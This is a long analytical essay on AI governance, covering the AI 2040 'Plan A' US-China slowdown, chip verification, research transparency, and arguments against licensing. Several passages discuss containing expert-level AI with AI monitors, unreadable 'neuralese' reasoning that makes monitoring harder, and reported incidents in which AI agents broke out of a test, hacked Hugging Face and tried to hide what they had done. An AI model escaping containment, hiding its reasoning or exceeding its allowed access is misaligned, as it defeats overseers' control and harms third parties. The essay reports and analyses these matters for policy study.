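A halt has to hold until researchers have learned to align superintelligence, however long that takes. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, proposes a deal that would have to hold for only about a decade. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China let AI research continue at a controlled pace, open it to public view, and use the more capable systems that result to work on alignment. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 with the deal and would have arrived in 2030 without it.

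The AI Futures Project is an American nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a forecast of a race that ends badly. Its researchers believe people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. They present Plan A as a recommendation and not a prediction. In an August interview with Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author who used to work at OpenAI, compared it with four alternatives:

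- **Plan D:** companies race as fast as they can.
- **Plan C:** the United States slows down by a few months, but keeps its lead over China.
- **Plan B:** the United States also slows China down, by anything from strict export controls to military strikes.
- **Plan S:** countries agree to shut down large-scale AI research, much as in the draft halt agreement.

The scenario includes an "AI Transparency Act of 2027" and other incremental reforms. Kokotajlo thinks such laws are good but do not change the situation much, because the race continues.

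### The steps of the plan

The authors assume that the US government makes good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats if cheating pays. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). With some details from the authors' other accounts, it runs as follows:

1. **Agree.** In 2029 a new US administration makes a deal with China. Large-scale AI research stops for about six months.
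2. **Control new chips.** The two governments order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to the factories.
3. **Find existing chips.** Sales records lead to most of those outside the large data centres. The authors expect to locate 98.5 per cent.
4. **Move the chips.** They go to licensed data centres, where each country can audit the other. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.
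5. **Raise the limit together.** From the early 2030s, companies train better models up to a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time. People everywhere can use the models.
6. **Pause.** In the mid-2030s, development stops at systems about as good as the best human experts. These systems work on alignment inside secure data centres.
7. **Hand over.** Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

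If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue. But Alexander argues against planning a much longer one. Arms agreements tend to collapse, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that has hidden chips will eventually build something dangerous with them. And as chips and algorithms improve, dangerous training would eventually need so little hardware that inspectors couldn't find it.

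During the pause, safety depends mainly on keeping the AI systems contained. Other AI systems, from different companies and countries, would watch everything they do and pass anything suspicious to human monitors. Alexander accepts that this would not contain a superintelligence. In the discussion of *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of responses, one reader doubts that it would contain even systems as capable as human experts, and expects people to lose control once millions of brilliant systems are at work, however strict the rules.

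In Convergence Analysis's terms, the deal is a strategy and the handover is the end state, a version of its "AI leviathan". Even with perfect compliance with the deal, Plan A could therefore bring existential security only if the alignment research succeeds.

### What inspectors would have to detect

A country could cheat by hiding chips from the inspectors or by misusing the chips they know about.

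Large numbers of chips are hard to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the computing power used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and that the large clusters this training uses are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the host country let them in. One reply on behalf of Plan A in the discussion of Mowshowitz's survey estimates that a hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power a leading company had before the deal.

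To prevent misuse of declared chips, the plan divides data centres into two kinds. Inference centres run approved models for customers and have slow connections between chips to make training impractical, as in the draft halt agreement. Research centres can train new models, so monitors record everything that happens there. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One method would need purpose-built monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data centre that can check sensitive information without revealing it.

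The cost looks modest. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than 10 billion dollars and that each new data centre would cost 0.1 to 1 per cent more.

The reply in the discussion of Mowshowitz's survey also estimates a chance of about 10 per cent that a hidden project would reach expert-level AI undetected before 2040, and about 50 per cent that the deal will collapse or seriously weaken by then. If these guesses are roughly right, better inspections would address the less likely of the two dangers.

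### What openness is for

The disclosures that SB 53 and similar laws require may help a regulator or customer judge a company, but they do little to reassure a rival government, which has no reason to believe a company's own summary.

Plan A requires enough transparency for each country to verify for itself that the other is complying with the slowdown. If American officials cannot tell whether a Chinese laboratory is training a forbidden model, they have a reason to start training one too in case it is, and Chinese officials face the same problem. Reliable inspection removes that reason without requiring either side to trust the other's intentions.

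However, two governments can carry out inspections without making the research public. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, compares four arrangements that would all let the United States and China check the deal.

| Arrangement | Who can see the research | New models? | Share of new algorithms expected to leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | Yes | About 67% |
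| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a secure site; outsiders get edited reports | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or communicate with outsiders | Yes | About 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody needs to, because large-scale research has stopped | No | Does not apply |

The supplement calls the leak figures very rough and says it was not written by security experts. It still recommends total research transparency, because it considers bad regulation a greater concern than hidden projects. If only a few officials could see the evidence, they would depend on advice from the companies they regulate. With open research, academics and competitors could look for mistakes in a safety case, and courts could tell whether a regulator was treating companies fairly.

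Code, experiments and training methods would be open to everyone, and anyone could pay to run tests on the latest models. Model weights would stay inside the research centres, apart from copies sent to the inference centres. To help protect the weights, the centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. A one-terabyte model could still pass through such a connection in about 12 days, so someone would also have to check the outgoing data.

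**Sharing research makes cheating less rewarding.** The supplement's example is "neuralese", a way for models to reason in a form that people cannot read. Many researchers think it would be safer to keep reasoning readable. But a company that avoids neuralese might lose to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to study it. If all research were public, competitors would notice the work and could copy any success at once, so a company would gain no lasting advantage from making its models harder to monitor.

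The same reasoning applies to countries. When companies in many countries have similar algorithms and models, a government that breaks the deal starts with a smaller lead than it would have in a secret race. Sharing also makes it harder for one company or government to control all the best systems, or to train hidden loyalties into them. But a lead of a few weeks could still be decisive if AI research became fast enough.

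The supplement lists two drawbacks of full openness. Companies might avoid tests that could embarrass them, since they could not hide the results. The leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose giving their secrets to competitors and China.

### Cotra's assessment

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and has recent experience of studying companies whose research isn't open. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had to send companies a questionnaire and show that each question was obviously connected to misalignment. It could ask whether a model used neuralese, but not for a detailed description of how the company trained the model. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security by asking whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the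 companies could remove information before publication. For months, only a very small group at METR could discuss all the evidence.

Cotra thinks total research transparency would "fundamentally and radically simplify" the governance of alignment. Scientists would not have to know in advance which facts would matter, and could discuss their ideas with anyone from the start. Once they agreed that a practice was dangerous, checking whether a company used it would be almost trivial. Rules could also be less precise, because competitors would see when someone followed a rule's wording but broke its spirit.

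She does not expect governments to achieve full openness, because it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and a large part of America's lead over China. She thinks a more limited system of outside auditing is most likely, and she is optimistic about putting evaluators inside companies. But she warns that anything less than full openness would make it harder to know whether powerful systems deserve trust.

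### Could a better algorithm escape the controls?

Plan A regulates what people do with large computing clusters but lets ideas spread. Critics worry that researchers could discover and publish a much more efficient way for machines to learn, and counting chips would then no longer be enough. The draft halt agreement restricts research for this reason.

Supporters reply that Plan A would slow algorithmic progress. Companies would have less to gain from discovering new algorithms, and the participating governments could ban dangerous ones and get most of their progress from larger training runs. One supporter estimates that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Another says, in the discussion of Mowshowitz's survey, that sudden breakthroughs that work with far less computing power have been rare, and that he would worry more if the plan greatly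 increased the effort to find them.

That condition weakens the reply. Under the plan, an enormous number of expert-level AI systems would be doing research by the mid-2030s. Most would work on alignment or ordinary products, and monitors would watch for forbidden projects. But even a small share of their effort could exceed what human researchers put into the subject today, so the past rate of breakthroughs may be a poor guide.

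### Davidson's "dry tinder"

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, commented on a draft of the scenario and then published his main concern as *Plan A's Problem with Dry Tinder*. He compares an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, to a fire outside a city. In his comparison, Plan A stops the fire at the gates but meanwhile fills the city with dry wood, because it lets computing power keep growing. If the deal failed, the explosion would be much faster than without a deal.

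He calculates that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Kokotajlo suggested a factor of about three in his Lawfare interview. The table shows how much each factor would shorten an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

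| If the deal fails in | Computing power compared with 2030 | With a factor of five | With a factor of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About 15 days | About 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours | About 4.5 days |

One reader of Davidson's post objected that computing power is not the only constraint. Some experiments take a week no matter how many chips a researcher has, so compressing a year of progress into a day is implausible. This probably rules out the fastest scenarios, but governments could still have only weeks to respond.

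To address this problem, Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. New data centres would have kill switches that the rival country could operate. As a cruder safeguard, each country would build its new centres within the other's reach, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the other's new centres, leaving both with roughly the computing power they had before. Kokotajlo calls this a fail-safe. He thinks Plan A could work without it, but at greater risk.

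Davidson doubts that it would work, for three reasons:

- **Detection.** Inspectors might need several days to discover a violation, by which time the explosion could be over. The violator could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring.
- **Speed.** The violator could disable the kill switches in secret and send troops to defend its data centres.
- **Willingness.** This worries him most. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking. Here the same fear could stop a country from enforcing the deal, because it would lose its own data centres in return.

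Enforcement would also have to cover chip factories and robots, since a violator could otherwise rebuild quickly. By the 2030s these would be most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb a violator's data centres without waiting for human approval. That would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

Davidson's alternative is to stop the growth of computing power and let algorithms improve slowly. Less "tinder" would build up, which would also reduce the instability in Gan's model of a pause. But progress through algorithms may produce systems that are harder to understand, and algorithms leak more easily than chips. Davidson leans towards starting this way but is not sure it is safer.

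Davidson also worries about the balance of power. China's computing power would grow from about a tenth of the United States' before the deal to more than half by 2040. If the deal then failed and neither side destroyed the other's data centres, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race. Davidson still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would raise this danger, and he is sympathetic to the plan overall.

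### Would governments agree to it?

Nobody has yet shown the political will the plan requires. Mowshowitz reports the objection that China would not accept permanent inferiority and the United States would not accept equality, so the two would have nothing to agree on. He replies that many agreements look impossible until circumstances change, and that the gains from this one would be very large. He points to the Covid pandemic, when governments took only weeks to adopt measures that had seemed unthinkable.

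A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post warns that politicians may not connect AI with China, and that if voters become angry enough, taking over the companies would be a simpler promise than negotiating a treaty. Others want to go further than Plan A. In the debate *What's the Plan for Plan A Legislation?*, one participant argues that recent political momentum favours a shutdown.

The plan also says little about how countries would settle disputes over what to ban. In response to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the plan's authors said they had debated how much structure to impose and decided that open research and the threat to data centres would be a significant improvement even if governments had to improvise everything else. He invited critics to propose something better.

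Kokotajlo now thinks serious domestic regulation should probably come before a deal with China. In the scenario, little of importance happens before the deal, but he told Lawfare that domestic regulation would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which build on American progress. 80,000 Hours lists some early measures he favours, most of which incrementalists could support. They include chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers and a rule that companies use no more than 20 per cent of their computing power for research.

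The authors do not expect governments to follow their advice. In early August, Lawfare's host said the authors' latest estimate of the chance of Plan A was 18 per cent, up from 15 per cent before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face in July. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent.

If the deal has an 18 per cent chance of being adopted and, once adopted, a 50 per cent chance of surviving until 2040, the chance of both is only 9 per cent. A deal that failed in 2038 might still have gained valuable time, or it might have left the dry tinder that Davidson fears. Kokotajlo also puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt the plan. He accepts that this is like playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but thinks every alternative is worse.

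### The industry's version

Soon after the scenario came out, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the letter said governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this internationally. He was encouraged that OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it, because he had thought their position was Plan D.

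On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that AI systems were starting to improve themselves across the industry, and he proposed three steps:

1. Companies let independent evaluators work inside them.
2. Companies coordinate the pace of progress.
3. Governments cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had voluntarily delayed a model. The Associated Press reported that President Trump promised at the end of September never to "stifle" AI.

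The value of an embedded evaluator depends on what that person may see and repeat. In METR's first exercise of this kind, one employee spent three weeks testing a company's defences and could not discuss the work even with his manager. An evaluator with wide access and the right to publish could reveal much more than a questionnaire. But the Chinese government would have no particular reason to trust an evaluator invited by an American company, so the first step does not let rivals verify each other's restraint.

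A narrower kind of openness might be easier for companies to accept. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends "structured transparency", in which the parties agree on a few claims that outsiders can check while model weights and training data stay private. These checks could show that a country was respecting a limit on training. But companies would keep their algorithmic secrets, which would preserve much of the motive to race that Plan A tries to remove.

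The American and Chinese governments have taken a first step. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it does not give foreign inspectors access to data centres.

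## The case against licensing and stronger global control

Advocates of a halt or a verified slowdown think today's rules leave AI developers too free. Other critics think tighter control of developers is the wrong aim, because they expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do. They would rather protect possible targets of AI-enabled attacks, such as hospital networks, and guard the materials an attacker would need.

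Some of these critics say licensing would fail because the people it most needs to restrain would evade it. The relevant evidence is training costs, the spread of technical knowledge and inspectors' ability to find chips. Others say licensing would work but would restrict freedom or concentrate power too much, and their evidence is how licensing agencies and monopolies have behaved. Both objections can be true if law-abiding newcomers obey the rule and dangerous actors ignore it. They conflict if anyone can evade the licence, because its holders would then gain little monopoly power.

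### Can governments enforce a licence?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have argued against licensing since 2023. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they pointed out that a malicious developer can train a model without applying for a licence. Governments could make data centres report their largest customers, but as training gets cheaper, the reports would have to cover smaller and smaller customers. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. Training Falcon, a leading open language model in 2023, took 384 Nvidia chips 60 days. That would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the cloud prices Kapoor and Narayanan quote, but they estimate that the real cost was below $1 million because bulk buyers pay less.

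They concluded that a licence would gain a few years at most. The arithmetic supports this for any fixed level of capability. If costs fell as fast as they did for image classifiers, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in about eight and a half years. It would take a little over four years if costs fell threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume.

In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* cut the estimate to a few months because open-weight models now follow the frontier so closely. Nuclear non-proliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but according to the paper, AI has no equivalent bottleneck. A government determined to stop the spread would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers.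 The paper asks supporters of licensing at which of these steps they would stop.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard says that people could train a model together over the internet. He notes that the world then had more computing power in gaming machines than in AI, and that volunteers had already pooled their home computers for scientific projects. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, compares unlicensed AI to pirate radio. One station his staff shut down consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

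These arguments are much stronger for misuse than for a race to superintelligence. A terrorist can wait until a dangerous capability becomes cheap. The first superintelligence would probably need some of the world's largest data centres, whose owners cannot easily hide them or ignore the law. Wheeler acknowledges that pirate stations reach only a neighbourhood, and home computers lack the fast connections that frontier training currently needs. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* therefore proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. Self-improving AI would need huge amounts of new capacity, so even a crude limit could cause a significant delay.

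Even against misuse, a short delay can help. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The enforcement objection shows that licensing cannot contain a given capability for long, but licensing might still slow the development of more advanced models.

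### Four instruments and their weaknesses

A rule can also fail because nobody knows how to write it or has the staff to run it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, examines these risks for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It considers whether engineers have agreed methods for doing what each rule requires, whether a government agency could administer the rule, and whether the rule's goals conflict. It does not consider whether Congress would pass the rules.

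| Instrument | Technical difficulty | Institutional difficulty | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers may be unable to collect the information | Agencies need experts to identify and check what matters | Burdens some firms too heavily, or defeats its own purpose |
| Registration | The criteria may not match the risk | Too many filings, evasion, poor coordination between agencies | May undermine independent evaluation |
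| Licensing | Hard to set one standard for every use of a model | Supervision and enforcement | Protects established companies |
| Auditing | Hard to find uniform criteria that auditors can apply | Keeping auditors independent | Effective but expensive |

Guha and colleagues' main example is biological weapons. In an unpublished MIT study, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained how to make them. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. They suggest that if open models are multiplying faster than laboratories and suppliers of raw materials, governments may do better to control the laboratories and suppliers.

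The essay dates from around the time of President Biden's 2023 executive order, and its claim that models add little to public sources no longer holds in at least one field. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, which public sources could not have supplied. The essay's points about administrative problems hold up better. Illinois avoids the lack of agreed audit criteria by having auditors check each company mainly against the company's own framework. Aguirre's licensing scheme could not do this, because an authority would have to decide what counts as proof of bounded risk.

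Critics of licensing disagree about who should regulate AI. Guha and colleagues advise against a new AI super-agency. They recommend reports of harmful incidents and public oversight of private auditors, and some states have since adopted similar measures. Wheeler also rejects licensing but wants a dedicated agency that can enforce standards on every provider, not only the largest.

### Does licensing concentrate power?

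Howard thinks a licence would be dangerous even if it worked. His argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, any more than a computer or a pen.
2. A regulator who insists on safety therefore has to keep the public away from the full model and allow only a restricted service.
3. People inside the licensed companies keep the full version, which they can modify and use to build better models.
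4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, they gain power over everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them.

Others would then try to steal the models or take over the organisations that hold them. The licensing board would have the final say over who may build the most powerful technology, and could become the most powerful group in the world. Howard would instead regulate how people use AI, with liability for harmful applications and compulsory disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

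He also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But developers use a model when they test it, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, with no customer involved. A rule that covers only finished products would not cover such tests.

Wheeler has direct experience of a licensing system that went wrong, as his commission oversaw more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. In return for their licences, broadcasters had to serve the public by offering a diversity of voices and fair coverage, but over time the industry persuaded regulators to weaken or drop these duties. The licences made their holders rich enough to influence the rules. This is one agency's history, and aviation regulators seem to have done better, but it shows that companies can keep their licences even after the obligations that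 justified them have been weakened or dropped.

Kapoor and Narayanan worry about what they call monoculture, in which society depends on a few similar models. If thousands of applications run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, someone it rejects may be rejected everywhere. Fewer independent researchers would also be able to study the best systems closely.

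This argument counts against licensing only if an unregulated race would spread power more widely than licensing would. Howard himself describes how power can concentrate without licences, as companies use their best models to build better ones and their customers' data to improve them. If AI takes over AI research, the leader could pull so far ahead that one to ten people would control a superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues fear. A licence that held the leader back could then prevent a worse concentration of power. But if open-weight models keep matching the leading models within months, the race spreads capabilities widely, and a licence that banned open-weight models would reverse this. The present gap between open-weight and leading models favours the critics of licensing, though it could widen quickly if AI systems are starting to improve themselves, as Amodei claims.

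A halt would concentrate power in governments. No company would own a system above the limit, but the United States and China would each hold a veto over the agreement, and members could bomb a violator's data centres. Plan A partly answers Howard by opening the research to almost everyone, although access to the weights would remain restricted.

Open models do not automatically spread power either. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* criticises both a July 2026 letter in favour of open-weight models and "Pacing the Frontier" for leaving private ownership intact. More than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, eventually signed the July letter. The article also warns that government-backed pacing could make a few companies indispensable for defining the dangers and writing the rules.

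### The cost to freedom

Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it has three features: it restricts people before any harm has occurred, it burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. A licensing requirement passed by a legislature would have only the first two. Kapoor and Narayanan hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and many reasonable people reject predictions of an AI catastrophe.

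They cite encryption as a historical warning. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed secret access for itself and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But they also recall that Americans accepted more government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. Some past restrictions were foolish and others were widely accepted, so these precedents don't show how dangerous AI is.

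The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay Kapoor and Narayanan were answering, considers AI abnormal because it can gain dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. If he is right, waiting for demonstrated harm means letting companies test AI on the public. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that his argument would justify controlling almost any research with unknown results. A limit on computation at least applies to identifiable projects, and legislators can debate it openly.

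### Objections to leaving the semi-anarchic condition

National licensing would leave most of the semi-anarchic condition in place. Some critics object to closing the two gaps Bostrom identifies, even if governments could do it.

In his 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom looks for new benefits of strong governance but not for new drawbacks. He warns that extreme cases are a poor basis for law, because an unlikely disaster that calls for more government is hard to weigh against an unlikely disaster that government might cause. He also doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, since nobody has shown him data with such a trend. The lack of such data is weak evidence against a sudden discovery, because nobody could have predicted the Hiroshima bomb from a chart of bomb yields up to 1944.

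Hanson's deeper worry is that a world government would be a single point of failure. When one country adopts a disastrous policy today, others can learn from it and overtake it. A world authority could impose the same mistake everywhere, with no competing political system left to correct it.

An agreement limited to AI would leave countries free to compete in nearly everything else. Competition also corrects mistakes only if somebody survives them, and having more developers creates more chances of an irreversible disaster. If ten independent laboratories each had a 1 per cent chance of causing one, the combined chance would be nearly 10 per cent. But Hanson's objection remains serious if the agreement is hard to repeal, because a mistaken worldwide halt would deprive everyone of the benefits at once.

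The journalist Kelsey Piper has raised the problem of selective enforcement. A state that could see every offence would still choose which ones to punish, and officials could use that choice against their opponents. How much this matters for AI depends on what the state watches. A register of chips reveals far less about citizens than the cameras in Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon". But the draft halt agreement would also let officials interview researchers and track where they work, and Piper's concern applies directly to those powers.

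Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, considers global control of AI both unwise and unworkable. He argues that many countries would refuse to join and that a measure against one existential risk can create another. He recalls that Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that human life would probably end before the century did unless a single government held all the major weapons. Russell was wrong, but surviving once is weak evidence about the odds, since even a world with a 50% chance of nuclear war would avoid it half the time. The Cold War also involved some international control, through treaties on testing and proliferation, and Thierer accepts that treaties can help with some threats.

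*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) points out that the United States and China are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly increase a state's power. This makes an agreement hard to reach, but it is also why supporters want one. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Kaushik Basu notes that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while no other country had them, so American dominance in AI might be more dangerous than parity with China. He still wants a global agreement, because companies or countries that each pursue their own interest may produce the worst outcome for all.

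### Acting before a technology exists

The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks Bostrom's definition starts too late, because limited policing, limited global governance and mixed motives matter only after someone has invented the dangerous technology. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that researchers map possible technologies and how each depends on others, so that governments could steer away from the dangerous ones before anyone invents them. The map wouldn't need every detail, just as a good mechanic needs to know only how a car's main groups of parts work together and which ones tend to fail. Ćirković offers the map as an addition to Bostrom's proposals.

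A map would not stop anyone from taking a dangerous route, so governments would need some of Bostrom's policing and coordination to act on it. The map might also guide attackers. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares some dangerous ideas to demons that people can summon by saying their true names. He suspects that early warnings about AI inspired some of the founders of the leading AI companies. For AI policy, Ćirković's point is as much an argument for licensing as against it, because it favours controls on training over controls on release. Only controls on training can take effect before the system exists.

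He also argues that mass surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after suffering under the Cultural Revolution. Bostrom's assumptions suggest the effect would be modest. If repression doubled an apocalyptic residual of 8,000 people, the risk would rise by about 8 per cent, just as halving the residual would reduce the risk only slightly. Good surveillance could outweigh that increase, but surveillance that angers people without stopping attacks would leave everyone worse off.

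### What resilience would involve

Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they sort the measures into four groups:

- **Stronger institutions in general**, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Knowledge and skills**, including research on AI risks, transparency duties and technical experts in government.
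- **Specific defences**, such as early-warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Wider access and competition**, including open-weight models and several regulators instead of one.

They expect people with very different views of AI to agree on the first three groups, but concede that the last could make a superintelligence harder to control.

Resilience against cyberattacks would mean paying people to find flaws and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. Software that finds vulnerabilities far faster than any human has been freely available for years, and defenders have gained from it because they have better access to their own systems. Resilience against biological attacks would mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to try to make weapons with AI's help.

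Several independent obstacles can give more protection than a single licence. If an attacker has to get past three checks that each stop 90 per cent of attempts, only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. But if AI makes attempts so easy that people make 1,000 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. Resilience therefore has to improve as attacks become easier.

Resilience also needs competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States has neglected it, partly because many agencies and private bodies have to cooperate. Restricting a few companies is easier and feels more satisfying. Guha and colleagues apply an institutional test to licensing, and by that test resilience may be just as hard to achieve.

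In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, they revised their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, much more investment in AI control (safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do), and standards for how AI companies organise safety. These are rules for developers, so the revised position is closer to the incrementalists' than the 2023 attack on licensing was.

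### When there is no chance to recover

Societies usually become resilient by suffering harm and learning from it. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and better defences followed. Nobody could learn this way from a catastrophe that killed everyone or put an uncontrollable system permanently in charge, so defences against such an event have to work the first time.

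Kapoor and Narayanan think the danger will probably become apparent early. Companies do not give a system important decisions until it has handled less important ones well, so a model that took orders absurdly literally would fail long before it could do great damage. They treat deception as an engineering problem and expect developers to detect it by examining the system's internal workings and using other AI systems. They think the recent incidents support their view, because the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done.

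The same incidents also weaken the argument, because the agents acted during evaluations, before the gradual process of earning trust could protect anyone. More capable agents may also be better at hiding what they do, so the early agents' clumsiness is reassuring only if companies act on the warning in time.

Kapoor and Narayanan also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. But astronomers had years to take measurements before the possible impact. An AI developer might build a potentially dangerous system before anyone has settled the question, and would have to decide what to do while the risk still looked real.

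Nielsen traces the disagreement to whether a "recipe for ruin" exists, meaning a simple, easily executed and immensely destructive method that is almost impossible to govern. If none exists, resilience and ordinary regulation could be enough, but if one does, its discoverers may get no warning. He imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where fire is unknown until someone learns enough chemistry to start one and the whole surface burns.

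Nielsen also makes the best case for resilience. Whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on the state of the world. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is already immune, so better vaccines and protective equipment could remove some dangers. No comparable defence against a hostile superintelligence exists today.

Kapoor and Narayanan advise governments to promote open-weight models cautiously and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. This is the hardest part of the programme to accept, because a government cannot recall a published model the way it can end a subsidy or rewrite a reporting rule.

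## Can regulators check what developers tell them?

Governments can change course only if they learn in time that something has gone wrong. Most of what they know about frontier models comes from the companies that build them, so someone outside those companies has to be able to check whether their reports are true and complete, and whether the evidence in them shows that a model is safe.

### Holding companies to their own promises

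California's SB 53 holds companies to their own safety commitments, but it gives the state no systematic way to verify that they comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, criticises the law for this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. California has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, so ARI fears that the state will enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

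The events of 2026 fit this description. When state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI in August about the attack on Hugging Face, they based their account on "public reporting". OpenAI did not confirm that a swarm of its agents had targeted a German wiki until Reuters had published the story. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In a statement reported in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training, evaluation and deployment.

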